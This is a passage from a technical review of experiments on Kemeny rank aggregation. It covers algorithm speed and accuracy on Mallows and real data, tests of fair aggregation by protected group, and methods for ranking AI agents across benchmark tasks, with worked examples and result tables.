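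Ali and Meila say that Borda's cost was never more than 2.5 percent above the optimum, but their conclusion also mentions possible improvements of up to 10 to 12 percent from slower algorithms. They do not reconcile the two figures. The 2.5 percent figure is reliable for the synthetic data, where their bounds put Borda within 2 percent of the optimum. They describe Borda's cost as significantly worse on the web searches.

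The speed comparison favours the integer program, which ran as optimised commercial code while most of its competitors ran in Java. Ali and Meila warn that implementation details can change running times by about a factor of ten. They also drew only one profile for each Mallows setting, so small differences in cost might not appear in a second draw.

### Why the generating ranking is not the Kemeny ranking

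In the hardest case, the ranking that generated the data disagreed with about 6 percent more pairwise votes than the best ranking the algorithms found. At theta = 0.001, each pairwise vote is almost a coin toss. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the less frequent side comes up 46 times on average, so a ranking that agreed with every majority in the sample would disagree with about 46 percent of the votes. Cycles rule out such a ranking, but the 6 percent gap implies that the best ranking found disagrees with about 47 percent. The generating ranking disagrees with 49.7 percent because it does not depend on how the tosses fell.

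When the input rankings are few and noisy, the Kemeny ranking therefore fits both real majorities and ones that arose by chance. At theta = 0.001, the Kemeny ranking needs an enormous sample to match the modal ranking. Even with four million rankings, the majority would have a 16 percent chance of wrongly ordering any given pair of items adjacent in the modal ranking.

Ali and Meila write that the generating ranking was suboptimal in all their artificial examples, and that they arranged this so the shape of the Mallows distribution would not influence the results. But the generating ranking was very likely optimal in the two datasets with 5,000 rankings at theta = 0.1. There the majority orders a pair of neighbours correctly with probability 0.9998, so the Kemeny ranking should match the generating ranking about 99 times in 100, even with 50 items.

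Meilă and colleagues had observed both situations earlier. With 5,000 rankings and theta between 1 and 3, every heuristic they tried returned the optimal ranking. With 100 rankings and theta close to 0, the generating ranking was never optimal, and different solutions had such similar Kemeny scores that almost any heuristic was good enough. Finding the optimal ranking was still hard, but it would have improved the score only slightly.

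### Three regimes and a quick test

From these results, Ali and Meila divide Kemeny problems into three regimes, each with its own recommendation.

| Regime | Typical data | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | Rankings concentrated around one centre, such as Mallows data at theta = 0.1 | Borda |
| Weak consensus | Mild agreement, or agreement on some positions only, usually the top | Local search or branch and bound, or the integer program if it finishes in time |
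| No consensus | Nearly uniform rankings, or groups with different centres | Borda or Copeland if a decision is unavoidable; otherwise report that no single ranking summarises the data |

When consensus is strong, many algorithms find the Kemeny ranking. Borda is one of them, as its asymptotic optimality on Mallows data would suggest, and it needs the least computation. When there is no consensus, slower algorithms find rankings with slightly fewer pairwise disagreements, but adding one base ranking can change the result, so Ali and Meila consider it misleading to read meaning into it. The choice of algorithm makes a useful difference only when the level of consensus is between these extremes.

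The labels describe how a profile behaves as an optimisation problem. Ten-item Mallows data at theta = 0.1 count as strong consensus, although each base ranking reverses 43 percent of the pairs on average. The label therefore does not apply in studies that define consensus differently.

Ali and Meila compare two quickly computed numbers to find out whether a slow algorithm is worth running. The first is the number of pairwise disagreements between the Borda ranking and the votes. The second is a lower bound on that number for any ranking, which is the sum of the minority votes on every pair. A ranking would reach this bound only if it agreed with the majority on every pair. The optimum lies between the two numbers, so if their ratio is close to 1, no algorithm can improve much on Borda.

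In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, the pairwise majorities are 33 to 27, 42 to 18 and 35 to 25, so the lower bound on the Kemeny score is 27 + 18 + 25 = 70. Borda gives the ranking b a c, which has a score of 86, or 1.23 times the bound. A better ranking could therefore exist, and the Kemeny ranking, b c a, has a score of 76.

On Ali and Meila's data, the ratio closely predicted the improvement from local search, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee a gain. For the three rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, the lower bound is 3 but the best possible cost is 4. Borda ties all three items, and some ways of breaking the tie give a ranking that is optimal even though its ratio is 1.33.

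A ratio near 1 also cannot distinguish strong consensus from none. Borda finds the Kemeny ranking when consensus is strong, and when there is none, all reasonable rankings disagree with the input rankings by about the same amount. To detect a lack of consensus, Ali and Meila suggest checking whether branch and bound accumulates many partial rankings that are almost equally good. For larger samples, they suggest rerunning an algorithm such as Borda on slightly varied samples to see whether the ranking changes.

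The integer program, which finds the exact solution, took longer when the Borda ranking was farther on average from the base rankings. Across 53 datasets (the 49 and a few variants of the real ones), doubling that average distance went with about 2.75 times the running time. Running time and degree of consensus did not predict each other, so a profile can be slow to solve and still offer almost no improvement over Borda.

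### Where the real data differed

Ali and Meila call the results on the ski data strikingly similar to those on artificial data with weak consensus. On the web searches, local search was again far faster than the integer program, by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and ended within 0.05 percent of the optimum on average. The Mallows experiments thus predicted which algorithms would do well.

They did not predict how much a good algorithm could gain. The quick test separated the web searches, ski races and synthetic data into distinct groups. Every synthetic dataset had a ratio below 1.02, including the ten-item Mallows data at theta = 0.01, which Ali and Meila had described as having weak consensus. Only the real data included the regime that matters most for choosing an algorithm.

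One likely reason is that the ski races and the web searches had more consensus near the top than further down, whereas a Mallows model makes every pair of neighbours equally uncertain, whatever their position. The Plackett–Luce weights produce more agreement at the bottom than at the top. With 50 items, the top two appear in the right order 50.5 percent of the time and the bottom two 66.7 percent. None of the synthetic datasets combined a clear top with a noisy remainder.

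Some of the noise in the web data comes from how Ali and Meila prepared it, following an earlier comparison by Schalekamp and van Zuylen. The four engines together returned about 315 different results per query, but each engine listed only 100. To complete each engine's ranking, Ali and Meila added the other 215 or so at the end in random order. Almost half of the pairwise votes in these rankings are therefore random. In the ski data, they put skiers who had not taken part in a race at the end in alphabetical order, which creates agreement that did not come from the races.

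The web profiles also have only four rankings each, while the synthetic ones have at least 100, and this difference alone affects the quick test. For 100 uniformly random rankings of many items, the expected ratio is about 1.016, in line with Ali and Meila's result. For four such rankings it is about 1.06, so a profile with no consensus would look like one with weak consensus. Chance could not account for gains of 10 to 12 percent, but it makes the clean separation between real and synthetic data less informative. A fairer comparison would have included Mallows profiles with only four rankings.

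Ali and Meila also warn about clustered data, where two or more groups each agree on a different ranking. In their extreme case, half the rankings centre on one order and half on its reverse. Every pair of items then splits evenly, so every ranking is a Kemeny ranking. They advise looking for voting blocs instead of computing a consensus. A single Mallows model cannot generate such a profile, because it has only one centre.

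Meilă and colleagues expect few real datasets to have a single centre. They imitated data with several centres by drawing the pairwise shares at random between 0 and 1. The Kemeny score then varied considerably between rankings, and for larger numbers of items their search improved on the best simple heuristic by a few percent. A better algorithm can therefore still help when the data have no consensus, which the three regimes don't allow for.

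### Shrinking the search before it starts

A later comparison uses Mallows profiles with as few rankings as the web data. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, Phung and Hamel (2025) look for pairs whose order is certain before any search begins.

Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but a ranking has y ahead of x with some items in between. Moving x to just above y, or y to just below x, gains the majority's margin on that pair but may lose votes on the items in between. If a weighted average of the two changes is an improvement whatever those items are, at least one of the moves must reduce the ranking's total disagreement with the votes, so no Kemeny ranking can have y ahead of x. An earlier rule by Milosz and Hamel weights the two moves equally, while the new one chooses the best weights for each pair. Each settled pair limits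 which items can lie between others, so the procedure repeats until it settles no new pairs, usually after one to three passes. An extension settles further pairs in a way that at least one Kemeny ranking satisfies.

The Mallows tests used 100 profiles of 50 items at phi = 0.9 for each number of rankings. The real profiles came from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The table gives averages, with the range for 19 real profiles in brackets.

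| Data | Base rankings | Pairs settled for every Kemeny ranking | Pairs settled for at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, 50 items | 3 | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Mallows, 50 items | 4 | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Mallows, 50 items | 10 | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| Mallows, 50 items | 20 | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| PrefLib, 100 to 240 items | 4 | 77.1% (61.1–94.2%) | 85.5% (68.4–98.7%) |

With four rankings per profile, the Mallows and real averages are fairly close. Part of the gap may come from an auxiliary step that Phung and Hamel used on all the Mallows data but switched off for most of the real profiles. The real profiles vary widely, though, and a tester who had seen only the Mallows average would not expect one on which the method settles just 61 percent of the pairs.

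Results on Mallows and real data differ more when the method has to approximate. One set of variants splits the items into blocks and solves only the small ones exactly. With four rankings, these variants averaged 0.08 to 0.43 percent above the optimum on Mallows data. On six real profiles with a similar limit on block size, the excess ranged from 0 to 3.5 percent. The real profiles have two to five times as many items, so the difference could be due to the number of items or to the pattern of disagreement.

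Phung and Hamel chose phi = 0.9 to make the data realistic but still hard. This is almost the same noise level as Ali and Meila's theta = 0.1, which gave some of their easiest problems at 50 items. The difference is that Phung and Hamel used 3 to 20 rankings, while Ali and Meila used 100 or 5,000. Computational difficulty therefore depends on theta, m and n together.

Fitting a Mallows model to the real profiles gave values of phi between 0.83 and 0.95, a range that includes the chosen value of 0.9, but the real profiles are probably noisier than these estimates suggest. The fit uses a Kemeny ranking as the centre, and a Kemeny ranking of four rankings is much closer to them than the ranking that generated them is. Four uniformly random rankings of 100 items, for which the true phi is 1, would give an estimate of about 0.965.

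Small profiles with an even number of rankings can also have very many Kemeny rankings. Phung and Hamel report profiles of 15 items and four rankings that have hundreds of thousands. A method can return one Kemeny ranking that is far from another, so on such data the Kemeny score of its output is a better measure than the output's distance from any one Kemeny ranking.

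## Testing fair aggregation by placing bias in the modal ranking

A Kemeny ranking is as close to the base rankings as possible, so if most of them place men above women, it usually will too. Fair aggregation methods accept more disagreement with the base rankings to treat groups more evenly. To test these methods, researchers need profiles that vary both in how strongly the rankings agree and in how biased they are. A Mallows model lets them control the two separately, using theta to set the agreement and the positions of each group's members in the modal ranking to set the bias.

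Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022) used this design in *MANI-Rank* for candidates with several protected attributes, such as gender and race. The modal ranking, which was the right answer in the recovery tests, is now the source of the bias, so a fair method has to depart from it. The data contain no unbiased ranking to recover, so Cachel and colleagues judge a method by how fair its output is and how much that output disagrees with the base rankings.

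### Measuring how a group fares

Their fairness measure counts mixed pairs, each made up of one member of a group and one candidate from outside it. For a group G with |G| members, the group's share is

share(G) = (mixed pairs in which the member of G ranks higher) / (|G| × (m − |G|))

A group with a share of 1 fills the top of the ranking, and a group with a share of 0 fills the bottom. Parity is 0.5, regardless of group size.

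The gap for an attribute is the largest difference between the shares of any two of its groups. The intersectional gap is the same quantity for groups defined by all the attributes at once, such as Black women. *MANI-Rank* calls these gaps Attribute Rank Parity and Intersectional Rank Parity, although higher values mean less parity. A ranking counts as fair if no gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

Small gaps for gender and race do not guarantee a small intersectional gap. For example, two men and two women from each of two races could be ranked in this order: man of race 1, two women of race 2, man of race 1, woman of race 1, two men of race 2, woman of race 1. Men, women and both races each have a share of exactly 0.5. But the men of race 1 and the women of race 2 fill the top half, and each of these groups has a share of 0.83. The other two groups each have a share of 0.17, so the intersectional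 gap is 0.67.

Cachel and colleagues measure disagreement by dividing the total Kendall tau distance from the output to the base rankings by n × m(m − 1)/2, which gives the proportion of pairwise votes that the output contradicts. The price of fairness is the increase in this proportion compared with a consensus ranking that ignores groups.

### How aggregation restores the bias

Sampling weakens the bias in a modal ranking. For example, let the modal ranking be A1 A2 B1 B2, with two candidates from group A above two from group B, and let phi be 0.5. Group A wins all four mixed pairs in the modal ranking, but in a sampled ranking it wins about 76 percent of them on average. Its probability of winning is 0.667 for A2–B1, 0.762 each for A1–B1 and A2–B2, and 0.838 for A1–B2.

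The typical base ranking is thus less biased than the modal ranking. Aggregation removes the noise, and with enough base rankings the Kemeny ranking is again A1 A2 B1 B2. Group A wins every mixed pair in this ranking, so the consensus can be more biased than almost all of the base rankings.

With four candidates, the closest rankings at parity are A1 B1 B2 A2 and B1 A1 A2 B2. Each overrules the majority on two of the six pairs. At phi = 0.5, the majorities on those pairs have expected margins of 0.333 and 0.524, so the price of fairness is (0.333 + 0.524)/6, or 0.143. The same calculation for other noise levels gives:

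| phi | Group A's average share in a base ranking | Its share in the Kemeny ranking of a large profile | Price of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 100% | 0.258 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 100% | 0.143 |
| 0.8 | 59% | 100% | 0.049 |

Noise narrows the majorities, so a fairness correction that overrules them adds less disagreement with the input rankings. In a large profile, noise does not make the uncorrected consensus any fairer.

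### Twelve profiles with little noise

For the main experiments, Cachel and colleagues drew 150 base rankings of 90 candidates. Five races and three genders give 15 intersectional groups, with six candidates in each. They built three modal rankings and named them by fairness, so Low-Fair is the most biased. The last column of the table gives values calculated with a normal approximation, for comparison.

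| Gap | Low-Fair | Medium-Fair | High-Fair | Uniformly random ranking, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Intersectional | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

A random ranking would typically fail the fairness threshold of 0.1, especially on the intersectional gap, because a group of six can easily end up high or low by chance. The High-Fair modal ranking is only slightly further from intersectional parity than a typical random ranking.

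The experiment combined each modal ranking with theta = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, giving 12 profiles. The expected-distance formula shows that these evenly spaced values do not produce an even spread from weak to strong agreement for 90 candidates, who form 4,005 pairs.

| theta | Pairs reversed in a base ranking | Pairs on which the majority of 150 rankings is expected to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.2% | About 12 |
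| 0.4 | 4.3% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | Less than 0.001 |

Even the noisiest base rankings agree with the modal ranking on more than 90 percent of pairs. At theta = 0.6 and above, the Kemeny ranking is identical to the modal ranking in at least about 99 percent of profiles. All 12 profiles have what Ali and Meila call strong consensus, and almost any method can find the consensus before fairness is considered. The experiments therefore mainly test how well a method repairs one clearly known, biased ranking.

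The tested settings leave out the range between 9.2 percent of pairs reversed and the 50 percent of uniformly random rankings. A setting of theta = 0.05 would have reversed about 28 percent. Committees whose members disagree on a quarter or a third of all pairs fall in this untested range, where the majorities are less certain and the choice of aggregation method could matter more.

### Which methods met the threshold

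The first experiment compared the plain Kemeny ranking with three versions of Fair-Kemeny, which adds fairness limits to Kemeny's integer program. One version limited only the gender and race gaps, another only the intersectional gap, and the full version all three. The plain Kemeny ranking had gaps well above 0.1 in every profile. Limiting gender and race left a large intersectional gap, as in the example with eight candidates. Limiting only the intersectional gap left the gender gap above 0.1.

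The second failure is less obvious but follows from the group sizes. A gender's share leaves out the pairs between its own five intersectional groups, in which a win for one group is a loss for another. Leaving them out widens the gap between genders. If f is the average share of the five groups, the gender's share is 1.4 × f − 0.2. An intersectional gap of 0.1 therefore permits a gender gap of up to 0.14. For race the limit is about 0.117. Cachel and colleagues conclude that every gap that matters needs its own explicit constraint.

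They then compared eight methods on the Low-Fair profiles. Three of them start from the Copeland, Schulze or Borda ranking and repair it by swaps. The repair step finds the attribute with the largest gap. Within that attribute, it picks the lowest-ranked member of the most favoured group who is still above someone from the least favoured group, and swaps that candidate with the next member of the least favoured group down the ranking. In the ranking A1 A2 B1 B2, it first swaps A2 with B1 and then A2 with B2, which gives A1 B1 B2 A2.

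| Method | Procedure | Met the 0.1 threshold | Disagreement among those that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Kemeny | Integer program with fairness limits | Yes | Lowest |
| Fair-Copeland | Copeland ranking, repaired | Yes | Second |
| Fair-Schulze | Schulze ranking, repaired | Yes | Third |
| Fair-Borda | Borda ranking, repaired | Yes | Fourth |
| Correct-Fairest-Perm | Fairest base ranking, repaired | Yes | Much higher |
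| Kemeny | Ignores groups | No | |
| Kemeny-Weighted | Gives fairer base rankings more weight | No | |
| Pick-Fairest-Perm | Returns the fairest base ranking | No | |

*MANI-Rank* describes the first four methods as ordered by decreasing disagreement, but its explanation, that Fair-Kemeny is optimal and Fair-Borda the weakest, fits only increasing disagreement. The differences between the four were small, particularly at low theta.

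The failures of Kemeny-Weighted and Pick-Fairest-Perm are little evidence about the quality of those methods, because both rely on some base rankings being much fairer than others, and the design did not supply such rankings. At theta = 0.6, a base ranking reverses 106 pairs on average. Even if every reversal moved a member of the least favoured gender above a member of the most favoured one, the gender gap would fall only from 0.70 to 0.58. At theta = 0.2, the gap in the same best case would be 0.29. A typical base ranking could not have a gap near 0.1 at any of the four settings.

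Repairing a ranking for fairness can reduce the number of pairwise votes it overrules. In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, Borda gives b a c, which overrules 86 of the 180 pairwise votes. If a and b belong to one group and c to another, the repair step swaps a with c. The result, b c a, is at parity and overrules only 76 votes, because it is also the Kemeny ranking. The price of fairness can therefore be negative when the repair starts from an approximation, though not when it starts from a Kemeny ranking.

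### What determines the price

Cachel and colleagues found that the fairness of the modal ranking had the largest effect on Fair-Kemeny's price of fairness. Theta made little difference for the fairer modal rankings, but the price rose with theta for the Low-Fair one.

Counting pairs explains the first result. Each gender has 30 members and 1,800 mixed pairs, so reversing one pair between the most and least favoured genders narrows the gap by 2/1,800. Reducing the Low-Fair ranking's gender gap from 0.70 to 0.1 takes at least 540 reversals, or 13 percent of all pairs. The Medium-Fair ranking needs at least 360 and the High-Fair ranking at least 180, before any changes for race and intersection. A fair consensus for the Low-Fair data must therefore lie further from the modal ranking than a typical base ranking does, even at theta = 0.2.

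The threshold matters for the same reason. On the Low-Fair data at theta = 0.6, the price of fairness fell steeply and roughly linearly as Cachel and colleagues relaxed the threshold, for all five methods that use one.

They attribute the effect of theta to low consensus "cancelling out" the unfairness of the modal ranking. The idea comes from an earlier version of the design. *Rank aggregation algorithms for fair consensus* (Kuhlman and Rundensteiner, 2020) introduced fair aggregation for two groups, and Kuhlman's dissertation, *Ranking for Decision Making* (2020), includes this work and describes the experiments in detail. Kuhlman filled the modal ranking from the top and gave each place to the favoured group with probability p. At p = 0.5 the order of the groups is random, and at p = 1 the favoured group ranks entirely above the other.

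Kuhlman's profiles contained 20 rankings of 50 candidates, and the illustrated values of theta run from 0.01 to 0.9. A base ranking reverses 47 percent of the modal ranking's pairs at the lowest theta and 2.7 percent at the highest, a much wider range than in *MANI-Rank*. When theta was low, the bias largely vanished from the profiles whatever the value of p, and enforcing parity added little disagreement. This added disagreement grew with both theta and p.

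Whether noise cancels the bias in the consensus depends on the number of rankings as well as on theta. Two of the 50 candidates are on average 17 places apart in the modal ranking. At theta = 0.01, a majority of 20 rankings puts two candidates that far apart in the modal order only about 60 percent of the time, so the consensus loses much of the bias. With 2,000 rankings, the majority does so 99.5 percent of the time, and the consensus keeps the bias. With 150 rankings and theta of at least 0.2, as in *MANI-Rank*, the consensus keeps nearly all of it. The lower price of fairness at theta = 0.2 must therefore come mainly from narrower majorities, as in the example with four candidates.

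Kuhlman also compared enforcing fairness before, during and after aggregation, at theta = 0.3. Correcting every base ranking before aggregation gave results that were neither fully fair nor as close to the base rankings as possible, with gaps of up to 0.06. Correcting the consensus afterwards achieved parity but added some disagreement with the base rankings. Only the integer program, which enforces fairness as a constraint during aggregation, achieved parity with the least possible disagreement.

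### Running times

In *MANI-Rank*, Fair-Kemeny, which adds fairness constraints to the Kemeny integer program, took no longer to run than plain Kemeny. Kuhlman found that the constraints added some running time, depending on the amount of bias, but that running time stayed steady across values of theta. The number of candidates was the main obstacle, as it is for the ordinary Kemeny problem.

Meilă and colleagues had found branch and bound fastest when the base rankings agree strongly, but with a fairness constraint, strong agreement can make it slower. If the rankings cluster tightly around a biased order and the constraint is strict, every fair ranking is far from all of them, and Kuhlman suggests that the search then cannot rule out any of the fair rankings. Some runs under these conditions exhausted 50 gigabytes of memory. With a loose constraint and theta = 0.3, branch and bound scaled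 much better than the integer program.

For large problems, Cachel and colleagues recommend Fair-Borda. With 100 candidates and theta = 0.6, it took 4.8 seconds to aggregate 1,000 rankings and 51 seconds to aggregate ten million. With 100 rankings and a looser threshold of 0.33, it took 0.4 seconds for 1,000 candidates, 31 seconds for 10,000 and about 50 minutes for 100,000. These timings are useful measurements of speed, but the largest profiles barely test aggregation, because with theta fixed at 0.6, a base ranking of 100,000 candidates reverses only about 0.002 percent of the pairs in the modal ranking.

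### When rankers do not share one bias

In a single Mallows model, all rankers share the same bias and differ only by random noise. *MANI-Rank* opens with a case that does not fit this pattern, in which four members of an admissions committee rank 45 applicants. One member places women and Black applicants at the bottom, while another spreads the groups fairly evenly.

Kemeny-Weighted failed on every Low-Fair profile, but it can reach parity on a profile without noise. Suppose that six of ten rankers submit the biased ranking A1 A2 B1 B2 and four submit A1 B1 B2 A2, which is at parity. The Kemeny ranking is the biased one, by six votes to four. Kemeny-Weighted gives the rankings weights from ten for the fairest down to one for the least fair. The four fair rankers then have a combined weight of 34 against 21 for the others, so the result is A1 B1 B2 A2. The share of the rankers' pairwise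 preferences that this result contradicts is 0.067 higher than for the Kemeny ranking.

If fewer than half of the rankers were biased, plain Kemeny would return the fair ranking without correction. If half of them favoured group A and the other half favoured group B equally strongly, the votes on every mixed pair would tie, and imposing parity would not increase total disagreement with the rankings. The experiments in *MANI-Rank* include no such profiles, which one could build by drawing from two or more Mallows models with different modal rankings.

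Its case study does contain biases that point in different directions. Cachel and colleagues took a public dataset that models the exam scores of 200 students and ranked the students separately by their marks in mathematics, reading and writing. These three base rankings have gaps by gender, race and whether a student receives a subsidised lunch. The table gives the shares for two groups and the intersectional gap.

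| Ranking | Women | Students with subsidised lunch | Intersectional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Reading | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Writing | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Kemeny | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Fair-Kemeny | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Women are ahead in the mathematics ranking and behind in the other two. These opposing biases partly offset each other in the Kemeny ranking, which has a smaller gender gap than any of the three subject rankings. All three subject rankings place students with subsidised lunches low, and the Kemeny ranking keeps that bias. A Mallows profile can reproduce this kind of shared bias, but not opposing biases that offset each other.

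All four fair methods reduced every gap to 0.05 or less, the threshold for this case. Cachel and colleagues say that under the plain Kemeny ranking, students with subsidised lunches would receive almost three times less scholarship money than the others. The two groups' shares do not support that figure, because they are 0.33 and 0.67, a ratio of two to one, and they measure pairs won rather than money. The case study also does not report the price of fairness, so it cannot confirm what the Mallows data suggested about that measure.

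Kuhlman measured how many reversed pairs parity adds, using real rankings of 50 American football players by 23 experts. Kuhlman computed the experts' consensus and then assigned the players to two artificial groups so that the consensus favoured one of them by a chosen amount. Parity added an average of 22 reversed pairs per expert when the gap between the groups was 0.2, and 54 when it was 0.4. At gaps of 0.6 and 0.8, the increase levelled off at about 67, or 5.5 percent of all pairs. The experts' disagreements are real, but the bias still follows their consensus order.

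### Later studies and a different measure of fairness

*Fairer Together* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2023) kept the Mallows design but changed the definition of fairness. Shares of mixed pairs treat the top and bottom of a ranking alike, but people who use a ranking pay most attention to the top. The new measure gives the candidate in position i an exposure of 1/log2(i + 1), averages this within each group, and divides the lowest group average by the highest. A ratio of 1 means equal exposure. In A1 B1 B2 A2, both groups have a share of 0.5, but the exposure ratio is only 0.79 because first place gets much more exposure than the other positions.

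The 30 profiles, each with 12 rankings of 20 candidates, pair each of five modal rankings with six settings of a parameter that Cachel and Rundensteiner call phi. The modal rankings have exposure ratios from 0.484 to 0.844, and phi ranges from 0 to 1. Agreement increases with phi, so it behaves like theta. If so, about 28 percent of pairs would be reversed at a setting of 0.2, making these profiles much noisier than those in *MANI-Rank*.

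Two new methods, the exact EPIK and the faster EPIRA, reached the required ratio of 0.9 in all 30 profiles. Fair-Kemeny from *MANI-Rank* often did not, and its ratio was sometimes lower than plain Kemeny's. When the modal ranking was fairest and agreement was highest, for example, plain Kemeny scored 0.83 and Fair-Kemeny 0.79. A method can therefore satisfy one definition of fairness while reducing fairness under another. Cachel and Rundensteiner also saw this on real data, including votes from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election, and they report that the main patterns on the Mallows data appeared in all six of their real datasets.

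Some finer conclusions from these profiles are weaker, because there is only one profile for each modal ranking at each setting. At a setting of 0, the modal ranking has no influence and all five profiles come from the same uniform distribution, but the exposure ratio of the Kemeny ranking still varied between 0.52 and 0.94. The 0.94 came from the profile with the most biased modal ranking. Cachel and Rundensteiner attribute it to voters whose rankings were relatively fair because they did not follow the modal ranking. The other four profiles had the same kind of voters and lower ratios, so the high value was due to chance.

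Expected agreement depends only on theta, but the measured agreement also varied with the modal ranking. At the highest theta, the plain Kemeny ranking matched 95 percent of the pairwise votes for the most biased modal ranking and 81 percent for the second fairest. Chance would explain a difference of only a point or two, so something else must have differed between the profiles. Comparing results across modal rankings therefore does not isolate the effect of fairness.

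*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reuses the same 30 profiles to test FairMC, an aggregation method based on Markov chains, so its test has the same peculiarities. One of its measures compares how many members of each group are in the top 10 percent of the consensus, which is two places when there are 20 candidates.

In *PreFAIR*, Cachel and Rundensteiner (2024) extended the design to voters who rank only some of the candidates. They placed four groups of 25 candidates one above the other in the modal ranking and drew 50 rankings at each of six levels of agreement from 0 to 1. They then kept either the full rankings or only the top 20, 40, 60 or 80 candidates in each. The task was to choose and order 20 candidates with equal representation of the groups. The PreFAIR method, which fills in missing preferences and reserves places for each group, achieved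 equal representation in every profile.

The other methods looked fairly good at an agreement of 0. At 0.2, the next level, Borda already had the worst possible score, with all 20 places going to one group, and it kept that score up to 1. If this parameter is theta, as its behaviour suggests, a base ranking at 0.2 reverses only about 8 percent of the pairs in the modal ranking, so the whole transition from no consensus to strong consensus happens between the first two levels. The experiment varies the length of the rankings in useful steps, but for agreement it in effect compares random rankings with nearly identical ones.

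In *Fairness in Aggregation*, Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) test fair aggregation on real-world datasets rather than Mallows data. They also use a different fairness criterion, which sets a minimum and a maximum number of places for each group among the top k. They consider statistical parity too restrictive and say it lacks the stronger guarantees of proportional representation. Their algorithm guarantees a fair full ranking whose total footrule distance to the base rankings is at most twice the optimum, and its results were consistently close to optimal in their experiments.

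*Fairness in Ranking* (2024) uses the Mallows model to reduce bias rather than to generate test data. It adds Mallows noise to a single, possibly biased ranking, which makes the result fairer to groups whose membership is unknown, with some loss of quality. In the four-candidate example, sampling around A1 A2 B1 B2 at phi = 0.5 reduces group A's share from 100 to about 76 percent on average, without using group membership. The benefit depends on using one noisy ranking directly, because aggregating many would recover the original order.

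## Testing methods that rank AI agents and models

Benchmarks with many tasks raise the same aggregation problem as elections. Each task ranks the AI agents by score, these rankings differ, and the evaluator wants one overall ranking. The agents are the m items, and the task rankings are the n base rankings. Unlike someone counting ballots, the evaluator has to estimate each ranking by running the agents, whose scores vary from run to run, and every run costs money.

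*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms for this situation. In each round, an algorithm chooses one task and two agents, receives a score for each agent and reports its current ranking of all the agents. The best algorithm gets close to the right ranking in the fewest rounds. The right ranking of real agents isn't known, so Lanctot and colleagues generated one.

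### From a true ranking to noisy scores

Their main experiment has 8 agents and 50 tasks, and its data come from four steps.

1. Draw a random ranking of the agents to serve as the true one.
2. Draw 50 task rankings around it from a Mallows model with phi = 0.3 or 0.6.
3. For each task, draw eight numbers uniformly between 0 and 100 and assign them to the agents in the order of the task ranking. These are the agents' mean scores on that task.
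4. Each time an algorithm samples an agent on a task, add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the mean.

By the expected-distance formula, a task ranking reverses 2.7 of the 28 pairs on average at phi = 0.3 and 6.9 at phi = 0.6. The scores are also very noisy. Neighbours in a task ranking have mean scores about 11 points apart on average, so a single pair of scores puts them in the right order only about 64 percent of the time.

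More rounds average out the score noise but cannot remove the disagreement among the 50 tasks. To measure the effect of that disagreement, Lanctot and colleagues computed Kemeny rankings from complete, noise-free task rankings, using 1,000 profiles at each setting. At phi = 0.3, the Kemeny ranking always matched the true one. At phi = 0.6, the true ranking had the best possible Kemeny score in only 82 percent of profiles. The binomial distribution gives nearly the same figure, because each of the seven pairs of neighbours has about a 2.6 percent chance of being reversed in most of the 50 tasks. In the remaining profiles, even an evaluator with unlimited runs would probably report a slightly wrong ranking.

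### Error measures and results

An evaluator may care only about the top k agents. The error measure therefore combines the share of the true top k missing from the algorithm's top k with the share of pairs within the true top k that it orders wrongly. For m agents, the first part has weight (m − k)/(m − 1), and the second has the rest. With eight agents and k = 3, swapping the first and second agents gives an error of 0.095, and swapping the third and fourth gives 0.238. At k = 8, the measure is the Kendall tau distance as a share of all pairs. Lanctot and colleagues average the error over all rounds, so algorithms that improve early get a lower average.

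The table gives this average after 10,000 rounds for ten of the algorithms, on the Mallows data and on real data from Atari video games.

| Algorithm | How it ranks the agents | phi = 0.3, k = 3 | phi = 0.3, k = 8 | phi = 0.6, k = 3 | Atari, k = 3 | Atari, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | Average score over all tasks | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Basic UCB | Samples agents with high or uncertain averages more often and ranks by number of samples | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.242 | 0.074 |
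| Elo | Ratings whose differences predict wins | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Proportional representation | Averages scores within each task, then combines the task rankings by ranked pairs | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Ratings that minimise a smoothed Kendall tau distance | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| KemenyEl | Kemeny ranking of the estimated pairwise preferences | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
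| Copeland | Number of other agents beaten | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.013 |
| Maximal lotteries | Equilibrium of a game played on majority margins | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
| Ranked pairs | Locks in the largest majorities first | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Nash averaging | Equilibrium of a game between agents and tasks | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.285 | 0.241 (online version) | 0.106 (online version) |

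On the Mallows data, plain averaging did at least as well as every voting method at phi = 0.3, and only proportional representation clearly beat it at phi = 0.6. Nash averaging did badly everywhere. Its game includes an opponent who picks the tasks on which agents score lowest, and the ranking of agents on those tasks may differ greatly from the true one.

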